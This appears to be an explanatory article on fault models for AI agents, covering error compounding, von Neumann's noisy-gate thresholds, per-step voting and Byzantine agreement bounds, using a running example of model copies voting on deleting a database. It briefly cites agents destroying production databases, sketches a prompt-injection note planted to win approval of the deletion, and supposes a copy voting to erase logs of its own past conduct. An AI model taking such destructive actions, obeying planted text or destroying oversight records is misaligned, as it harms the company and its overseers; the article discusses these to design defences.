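# Random, Byzantine and adversarial fault models for AI agent errors

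## What a fault model assumes and what it promises

A fault model is an assumption about which parts of a system may fail, how they may fail, and how many may fail at once. Engineers use fault models to design systems that must keep working when some of their parts fail, such as flight computers and replicated databases. Any proof that such a system is reliable depends on a fault model and does not apply when the real faults fall outside that model.

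The same reasoning applies to AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. At each step it reads what it has so far, chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the result. Because the tools act on real systems, one wrong step can do lasting damage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, April 2026) reported that a coding agent had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) described a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

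### Compounding and redundancy

A small error rate per step becomes a large failure rate over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, errors occur independently, and any wrong step ruins the task. The probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. About half of all tasks fail by step 69. To complete 100 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent would have to get about 9,999 steps in 10,000 right.

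The 37% figure is calculated rather than measured, and it is too low for real agents, which notice and repair some of their mistakes. The independence assumption matters even more. An agent that fails at every step of one task in a hundred, and at no step of the others, also has a per-step reliability of 99%, yet it completes 99% of its tasks. A per-step success rate is therefore of little use for predicting task completion unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

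The standard remedy is redundancy. The designer gives the same decision to several agents or model calls, known as copies or replicas, has a program compare their answers, and acts on the majority. If three copies each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. A hundred such steps all succeed about 97% of the time with three copies and about 99.9% of the time with five. Both figures assume that the program counting the votes never fails, an assumption that John von Neumann's construction for unreliable components does not make.

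### Fault, error and failure

The running example is an agent that is tidying a company's cloud storage. It finds a copy of a database that looks unused and proposes to delete it. Nobody can undo the deletion, so the system first has five copies of a model read the evidence and vote "delete" or "keep". A small program carries out the deletion if at least three vote "delete".

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are near synonyms in everyday speech. Their definitions mostly follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

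Suppose the company's auditors open the database once a year, but the inventory wrongly lists it as retired. The inventory entry is the fault, and it is dormant until something reads it. If one of the copies reads the entry and concludes that nobody needs the data, that conclusion is an error. The copy might still check the access log and correct the error, but if it votes "delete", it has failed.

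A component can fail without the whole system failing. In the taxonomy, the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. One wrong vote among five is a fault that the other four can mask, so the database does not fail. Similarly, a wrong output from a language model is a failure of the model and a fault for whatever depends on it. People who write about language models tend to call any wrong output an error, which blurs this distinction.

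Avižienis and colleagues also define failure by the system's intended purpose rather than its written specification. If the company's rule was "delete every database without a query in ninety days", the deletion follows the rule but is still a failure. The fault is then in the rule, and voting doesn't help, because five correctly working copies will all apply it.

### Two forms of guarantee

A reliability guarantee is a conditional statement that the system behaves correctly if the faults stay within the fault model. There are two common ways to write it.

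One kind of guarantee is probabilistic, holding "with high probability over random faults". If each of n copies errs independently with probability p, then the panel decides wrongly with probability at most some small δ. This guarantee sets no fixed limit on the number of wrong votes, provided that large numbers of them are rare enough, and it allows the system to fail when too many occur.

The other kind of fault model limits the number of faulty copies. If at most f of the n copies are faulty, the panel decides correctly, whichever copies those are and whatever they do within the permitted types of fault. With five copies and f = 2, there are 16 possible sets of faulty copies: one empty, five with a single member and ten pairs. The guarantee involves no probabilities and must hold for every set, including the pair an adversary would choose. If more than f copies are faulty, the system may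 still work, but nothing is guaranteed.

*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider's 1990 tutorial, prefers to specify fault tolerance by the maximum number of component failures a system can tolerate, rather than by statistical measures such as the mean time between failures. Stating that number makes the assumptions explicit. It also describes the architecture alone, whereas a good statistical record may only reflect reliable components. The tutorial adds that designers typically use component statistics to choose the number.

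Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, give the formula that connects them. If each of n parts is faulty with probability p, independently, the probability that no more than f are faulty is

P(f) = Σ (from i = 0 to f) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. The designer picks the smallest f for which P(f) reaches the target reliability. For five copies with p = 0.01, P(1) is about 0.999 and P(2) about 0.99999, so an assumption of at most two faulty copies would be wrong about once in 100,000 votes.

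The weak point is the assumption that machines fail independently. Junqueira and Marzullo describe six computers, two of them robust machines at separate sites and four in the same room under the same manager. For simplicity, they suppose that when one of the four fails, all four do. A designer who only counts machines would have to set f to at least 4 to survive one power cut in that room. Given the failure rate of a single machine, the formula would make four simultaneous failures look very improbable.

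Avižienis and colleagues call the match between assumed and actual faults "fault assumption coverage", and divide it into failure mode coverage and failure independence coverage. Failure mode coverage is lacking when a failed part behaves in a way the model excluded. Failure independence coverage is lacking when parts fail together although the model assumed they would fail separately. A designer can improve failure mode coverage by assuming the worst about each faulty part, but this doesn't improve independence coverage, because a common cause can still push the number of faulty parts past f. Assuming the worst also requires more redundancy and more complicated machinery, which Avižienis and colleagues warn can make the whole system less dependable. According to a University of Toronto lecture slide, nothing is guaranteed if the fault assumptions are wrong.

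### Types of fault, from crash to Byzantine

Fault models differ in how much freedom they give a faulty part. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, lists crash, omission and Byzantine faults, with each type including the ones before it. Two intermediate cases are useful for voting. St. Olaf College's course notes, *Fault tolerance*, have a separate entry for a server that sends a wrong value. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, define equivocation as sending different messages to different recipients when the protocol requires the same message for all.

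| Type of fault | What a faulty copy may do | In the vote on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Work correctly, then stop for good | No vote arrives |
| Omission | Lose some messages and deliver others | The vote, or the request for it, goes missing |
| Wrong value | Give a wrong answer, the same to everyone | "Delete" where "keep" is right |
| Equivocation | Give conflicting answers to different recipients | "Delete" to one recipient, "keep" to another |
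| Byzantine | Anything at all, including collusion | Months of correct votes, then a coordinated "delete" |

A fault model that lets faulty parts behave in more ways assumes less, but it requires more redundancy. Schneider compares Byzantine faults with fail-stop faults, which are crashes that the other parts can detect. If faulty copies only stop, any answer that arrives is correct, so f + 1 copies are enough to tolerate f faulty ones. If they can answer wrongly, a majority vote on the outputs needs 2f + 1 copies. For f = 2, that is three copies for fail-stop faults and five for Byzantine faults.

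When a single trusted counter receives one vote from each copy, a faulty copy cannot equivocate, meaning send different votes to different recipients. When the copies exchange votes and each counts them itself, a faulty copy can equivocate and leave the honest ones with different tallies. In *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) attribute to equivocation the need for more than 3f copies to tolerate f faulty ones, where more than 2f would otherwise be enough.

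The word "Byzantine" has a narrow and a broad sense. Avižienis and colleagues use it only for failures that look different to different users, which is close to equivocation. Schneider, Abraham, and Clement and colleagues use it for any arbitrary behaviour, which is the usual sense in work on agreement protocols.

For language models, the faults in the top two rows of the table are the easy ones to handle, because a call that times out or returns nothing has visibly failed. A model that misjudges the database still returns a fluent, well-argued vote in the usual format, and the counter can't tell it from a good one. In the taxonomy this is an unsignaled failure, and most of the difficulty with agents starts with failures of this kind.

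### Accidental and malicious causes

The table sorts faults by behaviour, not motive. Avižienis and colleagues make motive one of the eight viewpoints from which they classify faults. (The eight would yield 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely.) A fault is malicious if somebody introduced it to cause harm, and nonmalicious otherwise. Among nonmalicious faults, they distinguish mistakes, which are unintended actions, from bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. They also distinguish accidental faults from those due to incompetence, where a person lacked the skill for the job, though most engineers call every nonmalicious fault accidental.

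The same kind of fault can be deliberate or accidental. An attacker may only want to cause a crash. A worn electrical contact can cause unintentional equivocation by producing a voltage that one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. A language model that samples its answers can also equivocate unintentionally, returning "delete" on one call and "keep" on the next. Clement and colleagues count both software bugs and attacks among the sources of Byzantine faults.

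A Byzantine model covers faults whatever their motive, but the cause still matters, mainly because it determines whether there is a probability to put into the formula. Disks wear out at measurable rates. For intentional faults, Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004, quantitative evaluation of security was widely considered unfeasible or uninformative because it had no accepted basis in probability theory. They said the same of evaluating safety when design faults are accidental. They say this is why some specifications list the types and numbers of faults a system must survive. Aerospace engineers, for example, write "fail-operational, fail-operational, fail-safe" for a system that must keep working after each of two faults and stop safely after a third. Seen this way, the counting guarantee replaces a probability that nobody can supply, and against an adversary the choice of f has to rest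 on an argument about what the adversary can reach.

### Four ways the vote can go wrong

Suppose the company needs the database, but the panel votes to delete it. The wrong votes could have at least four causes, and each requires a different assumption.

In the simplest case, the copies make mistakes by chance. One misreads a date in the access log, and two others get something else wrong. These errors are unrelated, so independent random errors are the right model and the arithmetic for five copies holds. Such a panel will seldom be wrong, and adding copies makes it more reliable.

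The copies may instead share a misconception. All five run on the same model, which has learned to treat a database with "old" in its name and no recent queries as rubbish, so they all vote to delete it, and fifty copies would do the same. Avižienis and colleagues use the terms "related faults" and "common-mode failures" for such cases. They note that identical channels suit hardware that fails independently, while a design fault that recurs reliably calls for channels with separate designs. The designer has to make an assumption about how strongly the votes correlate, because a single copy's error rate contains no information about that.

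A third possibility is that an attacker leaves a note in the project folder which states that the database is retired and instructs reviewers to approve its removal. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. In the taxonomy, an outside attack succeeds only through a vulnerability already inside the system, in this case the model's tendency to obey text it was only meant to read. The assumption must specify which material an attacker can write to and how many copies read it. If all five open the same folder, one note can compromise all five.

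Finally, a copy may vote for the deletion because it serves an aim of the copy's own, perhaps because the database holds logs of the agent's earlier conduct. This kind of fault fits awkwardly into a taxonomy that sorts human-made faults by the objectives of the system's developers and users. Nor can p be estimated from the copy's record in the usual way, because the copy may vote correctly on a thousand routine proposals and wrongly on the one that affects that aim. A designer who wants to allow for this has to assume worst-case behaviour from any such copy and a limit on how many copies share the aim. If all five run on the same weights, a limit below five is hard to justify.

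## Independent random errors and von Neumann's threshold

The figures for panels of three and five copies in the previous section assume a vote counter that never fails. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956) drops that assumption. It shows that a machine can compute reliably even when every component sometimes fails, including the components that correct the others, provided failures are rare enough.

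### Noisy gates

The machines consist of gates, which von Neumann called organs. A gate reads a few wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1, and puts a 0 or a 1 on its output wire. Each time a noisy gate operates, it gives the wrong output with probability e, independently of the other gates and the state of the rest of the machine. Von Neumann chose this assumption because it was simple, and later in the text he called it unrealistic. He wrote that real failure rates would vary with the inputs, over time and between components. He considered only values of e below 1/2, since a gate that is wrong more often than that is a usable gate for the opposite function.

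Without correction, even rare errors eventually wipe out stored information. A one-bit memory can be made from a gate that feeds its output back into its own input. If the gate flips the stored bit with probability e = 0.01 on each cycle, the chance that the memory holds the right value after 100 cycles is about 57%, hardly better than a coin toss.

A second difficulty is that the final output can't be more reliable than the network's last gate. As long as each signal travels on a single wire, no design can reduce the machine's error below e.

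### The majority gate and the limit of one in six

Suppose three wires should all carry the same value, and each carries the wrong one with probability p, independently. A majority gate outputs the value that at least two of its inputs carry. The probability that two or three inputs are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the gate works, or if most inputs are right and the gate misfires. Adding the two probabilities gives the error p' on the output wire:

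p' = (1 − e)(3p² − 2p³) + e(1 − 3p² + 2p³) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If three such outputs, again independent, go into another majority gate, the formula applies again with p' in place of p. With e = 0.01 and an initial error of 10%, successive layers bring the error down to 3.7%, 1.4%, 1.06% and 1.03%, where it settles. The noise of the latest gate accounts for nearly all of what remains. In general the error settles at

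½ · (1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

which is roughly e + 3e² when e is small.

The square root has no real value once e exceeds 1/6. To see why restoration fails there, write p = ½ − d, so that d measures how far the wire is from a coin toss. The recursion becomes

d' = (1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³)

When d is small, taking the majority of three multiplies it by 1.5, and the gate's own noise then multiplies it by 1 − 2e. The product is greater than 1 only if e is below 1/6. At exactly 1/6, the formula reduces to d' = d − (4/3)d³, so d still shrinks, though slowly. With e = 0.2, each layer increases the error, from an initial 10% to 21.7%, then 27.2%, then 30.9%, and it eventually approaches 50%.

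### Alternating computation and restoration

Taking the majority of identical signals computes nothing new, so a useful machine also needs gates that combine different signals. Errors add up in these gates. If a three-input gate's inputs need not agree, the best general bound on its output error probability is e + 3p, where e is the gate's own error probability and p is that of each input. This bound is larger than p.

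Von Neumann's remedy was to restore the signals before each computing gate uses them. In his single-wire design, three copies of the preceding network produce each signal, majority gates reduce the error from p to p', and the computing gate raises it again to at most e + 3p'. The design works if this final error is no larger than p, which requires e < 0.0073. At that limit, the error on the wires is about 6%. Gates with 1% noise are therefore too noisy for this design, although they can easily restore a signal. The design also needs an impractical number of gates, because each further layer triples the total. A calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

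His better design replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same signal. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle are on, the bundle means "yes". If at most 7% are on, it means "no", and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Since the answer no longer depends on a single final wire, the error of the whole machine can fall below e.

Computation and restoration alternate here too. In the computing stage, N gates work side by side, each taking one wire from every input bundle. When the result depends on two input bundles, the output bundle has roughly as many wrong wires as the two combined, so two bundles with 5% of their wires wrong produce one with about 10%. The restoring stage splits every wire into three, shuffles the wires and sends them through majority gates in groups of three. If the gates work perfectly, this cuts the share of wrong wires from 10% to 2.8%.

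The shuffle is essential because three branches of the same wire are either all right or all wrong, so a majority gate that received all three would correct nothing. The shuffle is a fixed but complicated rearrangement of the wires that makes the inputs to each gate come from different places. Von Neumann warned that without it, the machine could retain its mistakes and perpetuate them. He offered a plausible candidate for the rearrangement and assumed the randomness his statistics required, but he did not prove that a suitable rearrangement exists.

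For bundles of NAND gates, which have two inputs and output 0 only when both are 1, von Neumann calculated that larger bundles can make the risk of malfunction arbitrarily small only if e < 0.0107. For e = 0.005, his formula gives a malfunction probability of about 3% per operation with 1,000 wires in a bundle, and about 3 in 10 billion with 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every 5 microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. With 17,500 wires, it would be 1,600 times more reliable. He considered bundles this large impractical for the technology of his day, though perhaps not for nerve cells.

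### Later thresholds

Von Neumann only sketched the statistics. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024), Dobrushin and Ortyukov made rigorous his estimate of how many gates a noisy circuit needs. Simulating a perfect circuit of G gates with a final error of at most δ requires multiplying the number of gates by a factor proportional to log(G/δ). If δ is one in a thousand, going from a thousand gates to a million raises that factor by only 50%.

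The limits of 0.73% and 1.07% apply to von Neumann's two designs, and better designs tolerate far more noise. The most precise results are for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller found that the exact limit for formulas of three-input gates is 1/6, which is also the error rate at which the majority gate stops restoring. Their design computes with the XNAND gate, which behaves like NAND when it receives one copy of one bit and two copies of the other. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (Oestereich and Galvão, 2018) explains that the computing gates in this scheme can have any error rate below 1/2, as long as the majority gates, which correct the errors, stay below 1/6.

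Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number k of inputs, for which the limit is

β(k) = ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2))

This gives a threshold of 1/6 for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven. The threshold for two-input gates took longer to find because two inputs can tie. Evans and Pippenger showed that formulas of NAND gates can compute any function if every gate has the same error probability, below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.86%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, then proved that no choice of two-input gates gives formulas a higher threshold.

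| Gates | Limit on e | Who found it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input majority, single wires | 0.73% | von Neumann | Limit of one design |
| Two-input NAND, bundles | 1.07% | von Neumann | Limit of one design |
| Three-input gates | 16.7% | Hajek and Weller | Exact for formulas |
| k-input gates, k odd | β(k) | Evans and Schulman | Exact for formulas |
| Two-input gates | 8.86% | Evans and Pippenger; Unger | Exact for formulas |

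Less is certain about circuits, which can use the same output several times. Unger conjectured that the two-input limit also holds for them. For three-input gates, the bounds he reports put the limit for circuits between 16.7% and 21.1%. All of these figures are for gates that fail at random, not for cases where an adversary chooses which gates fail.

### Voting at each step of an agent's task

The idea applies quite directly to agents. The copies vote at every step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next step. Counting the votes is the restoring stage that follows the computation done by the model calls, so an error spreads only if it gets the most votes.

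The main difference is that an ordinary program counts votes almost perfectly. Setting e = 0 in the recursion gives p' = 3p² − 2p³, which brings any error rate below 1/2 closer to zero. The limit of one in six no longer applies, and reliability depends on how often the votes are wrong. If another model call judges the votes, however, e is above zero again, and the chosen answer is no more reliable than the judge.

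Suppose each call is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and all wrong calls are counted as votes for the same wrong answer. A panel of five then errs when at least three calls are wrong, which has probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86%. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives the following:

| Votes per step | Error per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right |
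|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 5 | 0.86% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 97% | 74% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 99.7% | 97% |

Five votes per step are much better than one, but most 100-step tasks still fail. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 while keeping the same 97% success rate takes only four more votes per step, because the overhead grows logarithmically with the number of steps. Voting helps much less when single calls are unreliable. If each call is wrong 40% of the time, a panel of five is still wrong 32% of the time.

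The table is exact under its assumptions for a vote between "delete" and "keep", but pessimistic for questions with many possible wrong answers. If five calls return the right answer twice and three different wrong answers, the right answer has a plurality (more votes than any other answer) but not a majority. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that merging different wrong answers into one never raises the accuracy of a plurality vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) also treats the simple count of right and wrong votes as the pessimistic case when a question has one correct answer.

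### How many samples a long task needs

With plurality voting, the right answer can come up less than half the time and still win, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. The gap, γ, is the difference in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, the gap is 0.2, and a large enough panel will almost always choose correctly.

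Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, turn this into a theorem about whole tasks. Consider a task of s steps in which an undetected error at any step ruins the result. Suppose that at each correct state the samples are independent, at most A wrong answers are possible, and the right answer leads each of them by at least γ. Then the whole task fails with probability at most δ if the system takes a plurality vote at every step over a number of samples of the order of

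(1/γ²) · log(A·s/δ)

The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it rises slowly as tasks get longer. It is also inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples.

The theorem gives an order of magnitude, and a related bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) supplies a constant. Under this bound, a plurality vote over m independent samples misses the most frequent answer with probability at most A · e^(−mγ²/2), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. If each of the s steps is allowed a failure probability of δ/s, then m = (2/γ²) · ln(A·s/δ). In the example with 10% error, γ is 0.8 and A is 1, and the formula gives 26 votes per step for a 97% chance of completing 100 steps. The exact calculation gave eleven, so the formula gives enough votes but more than necessary. If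 the model is right only 55% of the time on a two-way choice, γ falls to 0.1 and the formula gives about 1,600 votes per step.

Better statistical methods can't reduce this by much. Zhao and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which every step is a choice between two branches, and a wrong turn can't be detected later because the model's answers are statistically the same on the wrong path as on the right one. They prove that any strategy that samples only at the current step and can't go back needs on average at least (1/(4γ²)) · log(s/(8δ)) calls per step. With a gap of 0.1 and the same 100 steps, that is about 150 calls per step. The bound holds even if the strategy decides as it goes how many samples to draw, and however it combines them. Tasks where later steps expose earlier mistakes can be easier.

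Where a reliable check exists, checking answers takes less compute than voting on them. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if a perfect verifier checks each proposed step and the agent retries until one passes, each step takes an expected (1 + c)/(1 − p) calls' worth of compute, where p is the error rate of a call and c is the compute for a check relative to a call. With p = 10% and c = 1, that is about 2.2 calls' worth per step, regardless of the task's length. Voting remains attractive for questions that have no perfect verifier, such as whether a company still needs a database.

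### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

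The MAKER system makes a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call. No call includes the long history of the task, so the input contains little that could cause errors. The team used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because they estimated that it would finish the task at the lowest cost of the proprietary models they tested.

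MAKER does not fix the number of votes in advance. It keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With a single wrong alternative that comes up with probability p, the race is a version of the gambler's ruin problem, and the wrong answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This rule uses more votes on steps where the votes disagree. At 10% error, a lead of four takes five votes on average and picks the wrong answer about 0.015% of the time, while a fixed panel of five is wrong 0.86% of the time. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 98% with the lead of four and 42% with the fixed panel. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so by the same formula a lead of eight would have about a 98% chance of completing every move in the 20-disk puzzle, even at 10% error. In the experiment, typical error rates were around one in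 a thousand, and a lead of three was enough.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or departs from the required format. It doesn't repair badly formatted answers because the team had noticed that they often came from muddled reasoning. The error rate also rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

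Such answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It did more to reduce the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the whole run would have had at most one or two such steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more when they used a long token limit and a program that repaired formatting. Stricter filtering removed a good part of them.

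The system solved the puzzle with no errors. The first three rounds of votes settled the great majority of steps, after which the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. The hardest step, 10,241, took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the team printed, the model had read one stack of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently. Votes counted together only if both the move and the position matched, so these two answers were separate candidates and split the votes for the wrong move.

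### Premises of the result

The team acknowledges that an ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, so the experiment is valuable for what it shows about error correction. It met four conditions that voting depends on, which an agent's everyday work may not meet.

Each call made one small decision, and someone had already defined the steps. If a call made ten moves with a 10% chance of error on each, only 35% of calls would get all ten right, and the rest could be wrong in many different ways. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. They leave open which real tasks can be divided into small enough steps.

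A program could compare the answers by checking whether their moves and positions were identical. But two good plans for reorganising a company's storage may have hardly a sentence in common. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) shows that this can make voting fail even when most answers are good. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are valid but divide equally among five different solutions, while the other 20% all give the same invalid one. Each valid solution gets 16% of the votes, so the invalid answer wins, and it wins more reliably as the number of samples grows.

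The right answer was also more likely than any wrong one, which matters because voting converges on the most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. The prompt spelled out the strategy, so the model only had to apply it to the current position. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one.

Finally, the errors differed between samples. When the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. A low average error rate does not guarantee that errors will differ between samples. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps and estimated its error rate at 4.9% per step. They predicted that 44.8% of chains would succeed if the steps were independent, and 51 out of 100 did. Yet the error rate of repeated samples varied sharply from one state to another, so a single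 error probability did not describe the data.

Voting is sensitive to that variation because it samples the same state repeatedly. If one step in a long task has a 60% chance of a particular wrong answer, a panel of eleven will choose that answer about 75% of the time, however easy the other steps are. Changing how errors are distributed can matter as much as reducing them. In one test in *From Discovery to Decision*, a permutation method raised the accuracy of plurality voting by 21.1 percentage points, while single calls were right about as often as before. When samples fail together because of a shared cause, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* points out, adding more samples cannot lower the vote's error rate below a certain floor.

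## Byzantine faults and the 3f+1 bound

Von Neumann's thresholds apply to parts that fail at random. The Byzantine fault model doesn't use probabilities. It assumes that up to f copies may do anything at all, and is used to determine how many copies a system needs to tolerate them.

The Byzantine fault model came out of SIFT, a project at the research institute SRI to build a fault-tolerant flight computer. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that tolerating one faulty processor takes four processors in total, and that tolerating f faulty processors takes at least 3f + 1. Lamport recalls in his notes on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one fault.

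### Two conditions for agreement

Suppose the company, to avoid depending on a single vote counter, now keeps the database at five sites and puts one copy of the model in charge of each. Each copy sends its vote to all the others and counts the votes itself. Two honest copies vote "delete" and two vote "keep". The fifth copy is faulty and equivocates, sending "delete" to the first pair and "keep" to the second. The first pair count three votes to two for deletion and erase their data, while the second pair count three to two against and keep theirs. The sites no longer match, even though every honest copy followed the rules.

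To prevent this, the honest copies have to compare what they received. In the version of the problem that Pease and colleagues studied, each processor starts with a private value, such as a clock reading, and the processors send messages directly to one another. At the end, all honest processors must hold the same list, with one entry per processor, and the entry for each honest processor must be its actual private value. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as every honest list has the same one. The honest processors don't have to identify the faulty ones. Once their lists match, they all apply the same rule, such as a majority vote, and get the same result.

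Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), reduced this to a simpler problem about one sender. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

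The first condition is agreement, which means no two correct copies decide differently. The second rules out trivial solutions, such as always retreating. To build the full list, the copies solve the problem n times, with each copy acting once as the commander and announcing its own vote.

Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver notices when an expected message is missing. A traitor therefore can't tamper with messages between two other generals, but he can lie about what he heard from them.

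### Three generals and one traitor

With three generals, the two conditions contradict each other. The proof compares three situations:

| Traitor | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What Lieutenant 2 hears | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he told me to retreat" | (Traitor) | Lieutenant 1 attacks, by IC2 |
| Lieutenant 1 | (Traitor) | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he told me to attack" | Lieutenant 2 retreats, by IC2 |
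| Commander | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he told me to retreat" | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he told me to attack" | Both do the same, by IC1 |

When the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants report truthfully. Lieutenant 1 hears exactly what he would hear if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 2 were lying. He can't tell the two situations apart, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently, which violates IC1.

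Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Further rounds of questions would not expose the traitor, since the rigorous proof by Pease and colleagues covers any number of rounds, even infinitely many. A traitorous commander can consistently answer one lieutenant as if he had ordered an attack and the other as if he had ordered a retreat. However long the chain of reports about reports, each lieutenant still sees what he would see if his colleague were the liar.

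The three-general result extends to larger groups by simulation. If a protocol let six generals cope with two traitors, three generals could run it by each simulating two of the six. If one of the three is a traitor, at most two of the six simulated generals are traitors, which the protocol can handle. The three generals could then cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so no such protocol exists. The same argument works for any n from 3 to 3f, because n generals then divide into three groups of at most f each.

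Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't help either. Suppose the commander sends a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, of the time he orders. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals could use a solution to this problem to solve the original one. The commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between asks the other lieutenant and copies his decision, or retreats if the other hasn't made one. Two loyal lieutenants' times differ by at most ten minutes, so one can't settle on 1:10 or earlier while the other settles on 1:50 or later, and they always make the same decision.

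### Four generals and more

With four generals, one extra round of messages is enough. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then holds three values and follows the majority, or retreats if there isn't one.

If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the commander's order, a true report of it and one possibly false report, so at least two of the three values match the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and truthfully share whatever values he sent them, so they all have the same three values and reach the same decision.

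To handle f traitors, the protocol repeats the relaying and takes f + 1 rounds. Fischer and Lynch showed that no protocol can guarantee success in fewer. The number of messages grows quickly with f. If every copy announces its own vote in this way and messages aren't combined, four copies exchange 36 messages to guard against one faulty copy, and seven exchange 1,092 to guard against two.

Relaying also fixes the vote at the five storage sites. If the fifth copy sends "delete" to two sites and "keep" to the other two, the four honest copies relay what they received, and each sees two reports of "delete" and two of "keep". Because the reports are tied, they all record the same default vote for the fifth copy, such as "keep", and reach the same count.

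### Quorums and overlap

Instead of using the long chains of reports, many systems have each copy wait for a fixed number q of matching votes before it acts. Such a set of votes is called a quorum, and two requirements on its size lead to the same 3f+1 bound.

First, the system must be able to reach a quorum when all f faulty copies stay silent. Only n − f copies remain, so

q ≤ n − f

Second, two quorums must never support conflicting decisions. Any two sets of q copies out of n have at least 2q − n members in common. If all of these could be faulty, they could vote "delete" in one quorum and "keep" in the other. The overlap therefore has to contain at least one honest copy, which votes only once:

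2q − n > f

Since q is at most n − f, the guaranteed overlap is at most 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f. This exceeds f only if n > 3f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

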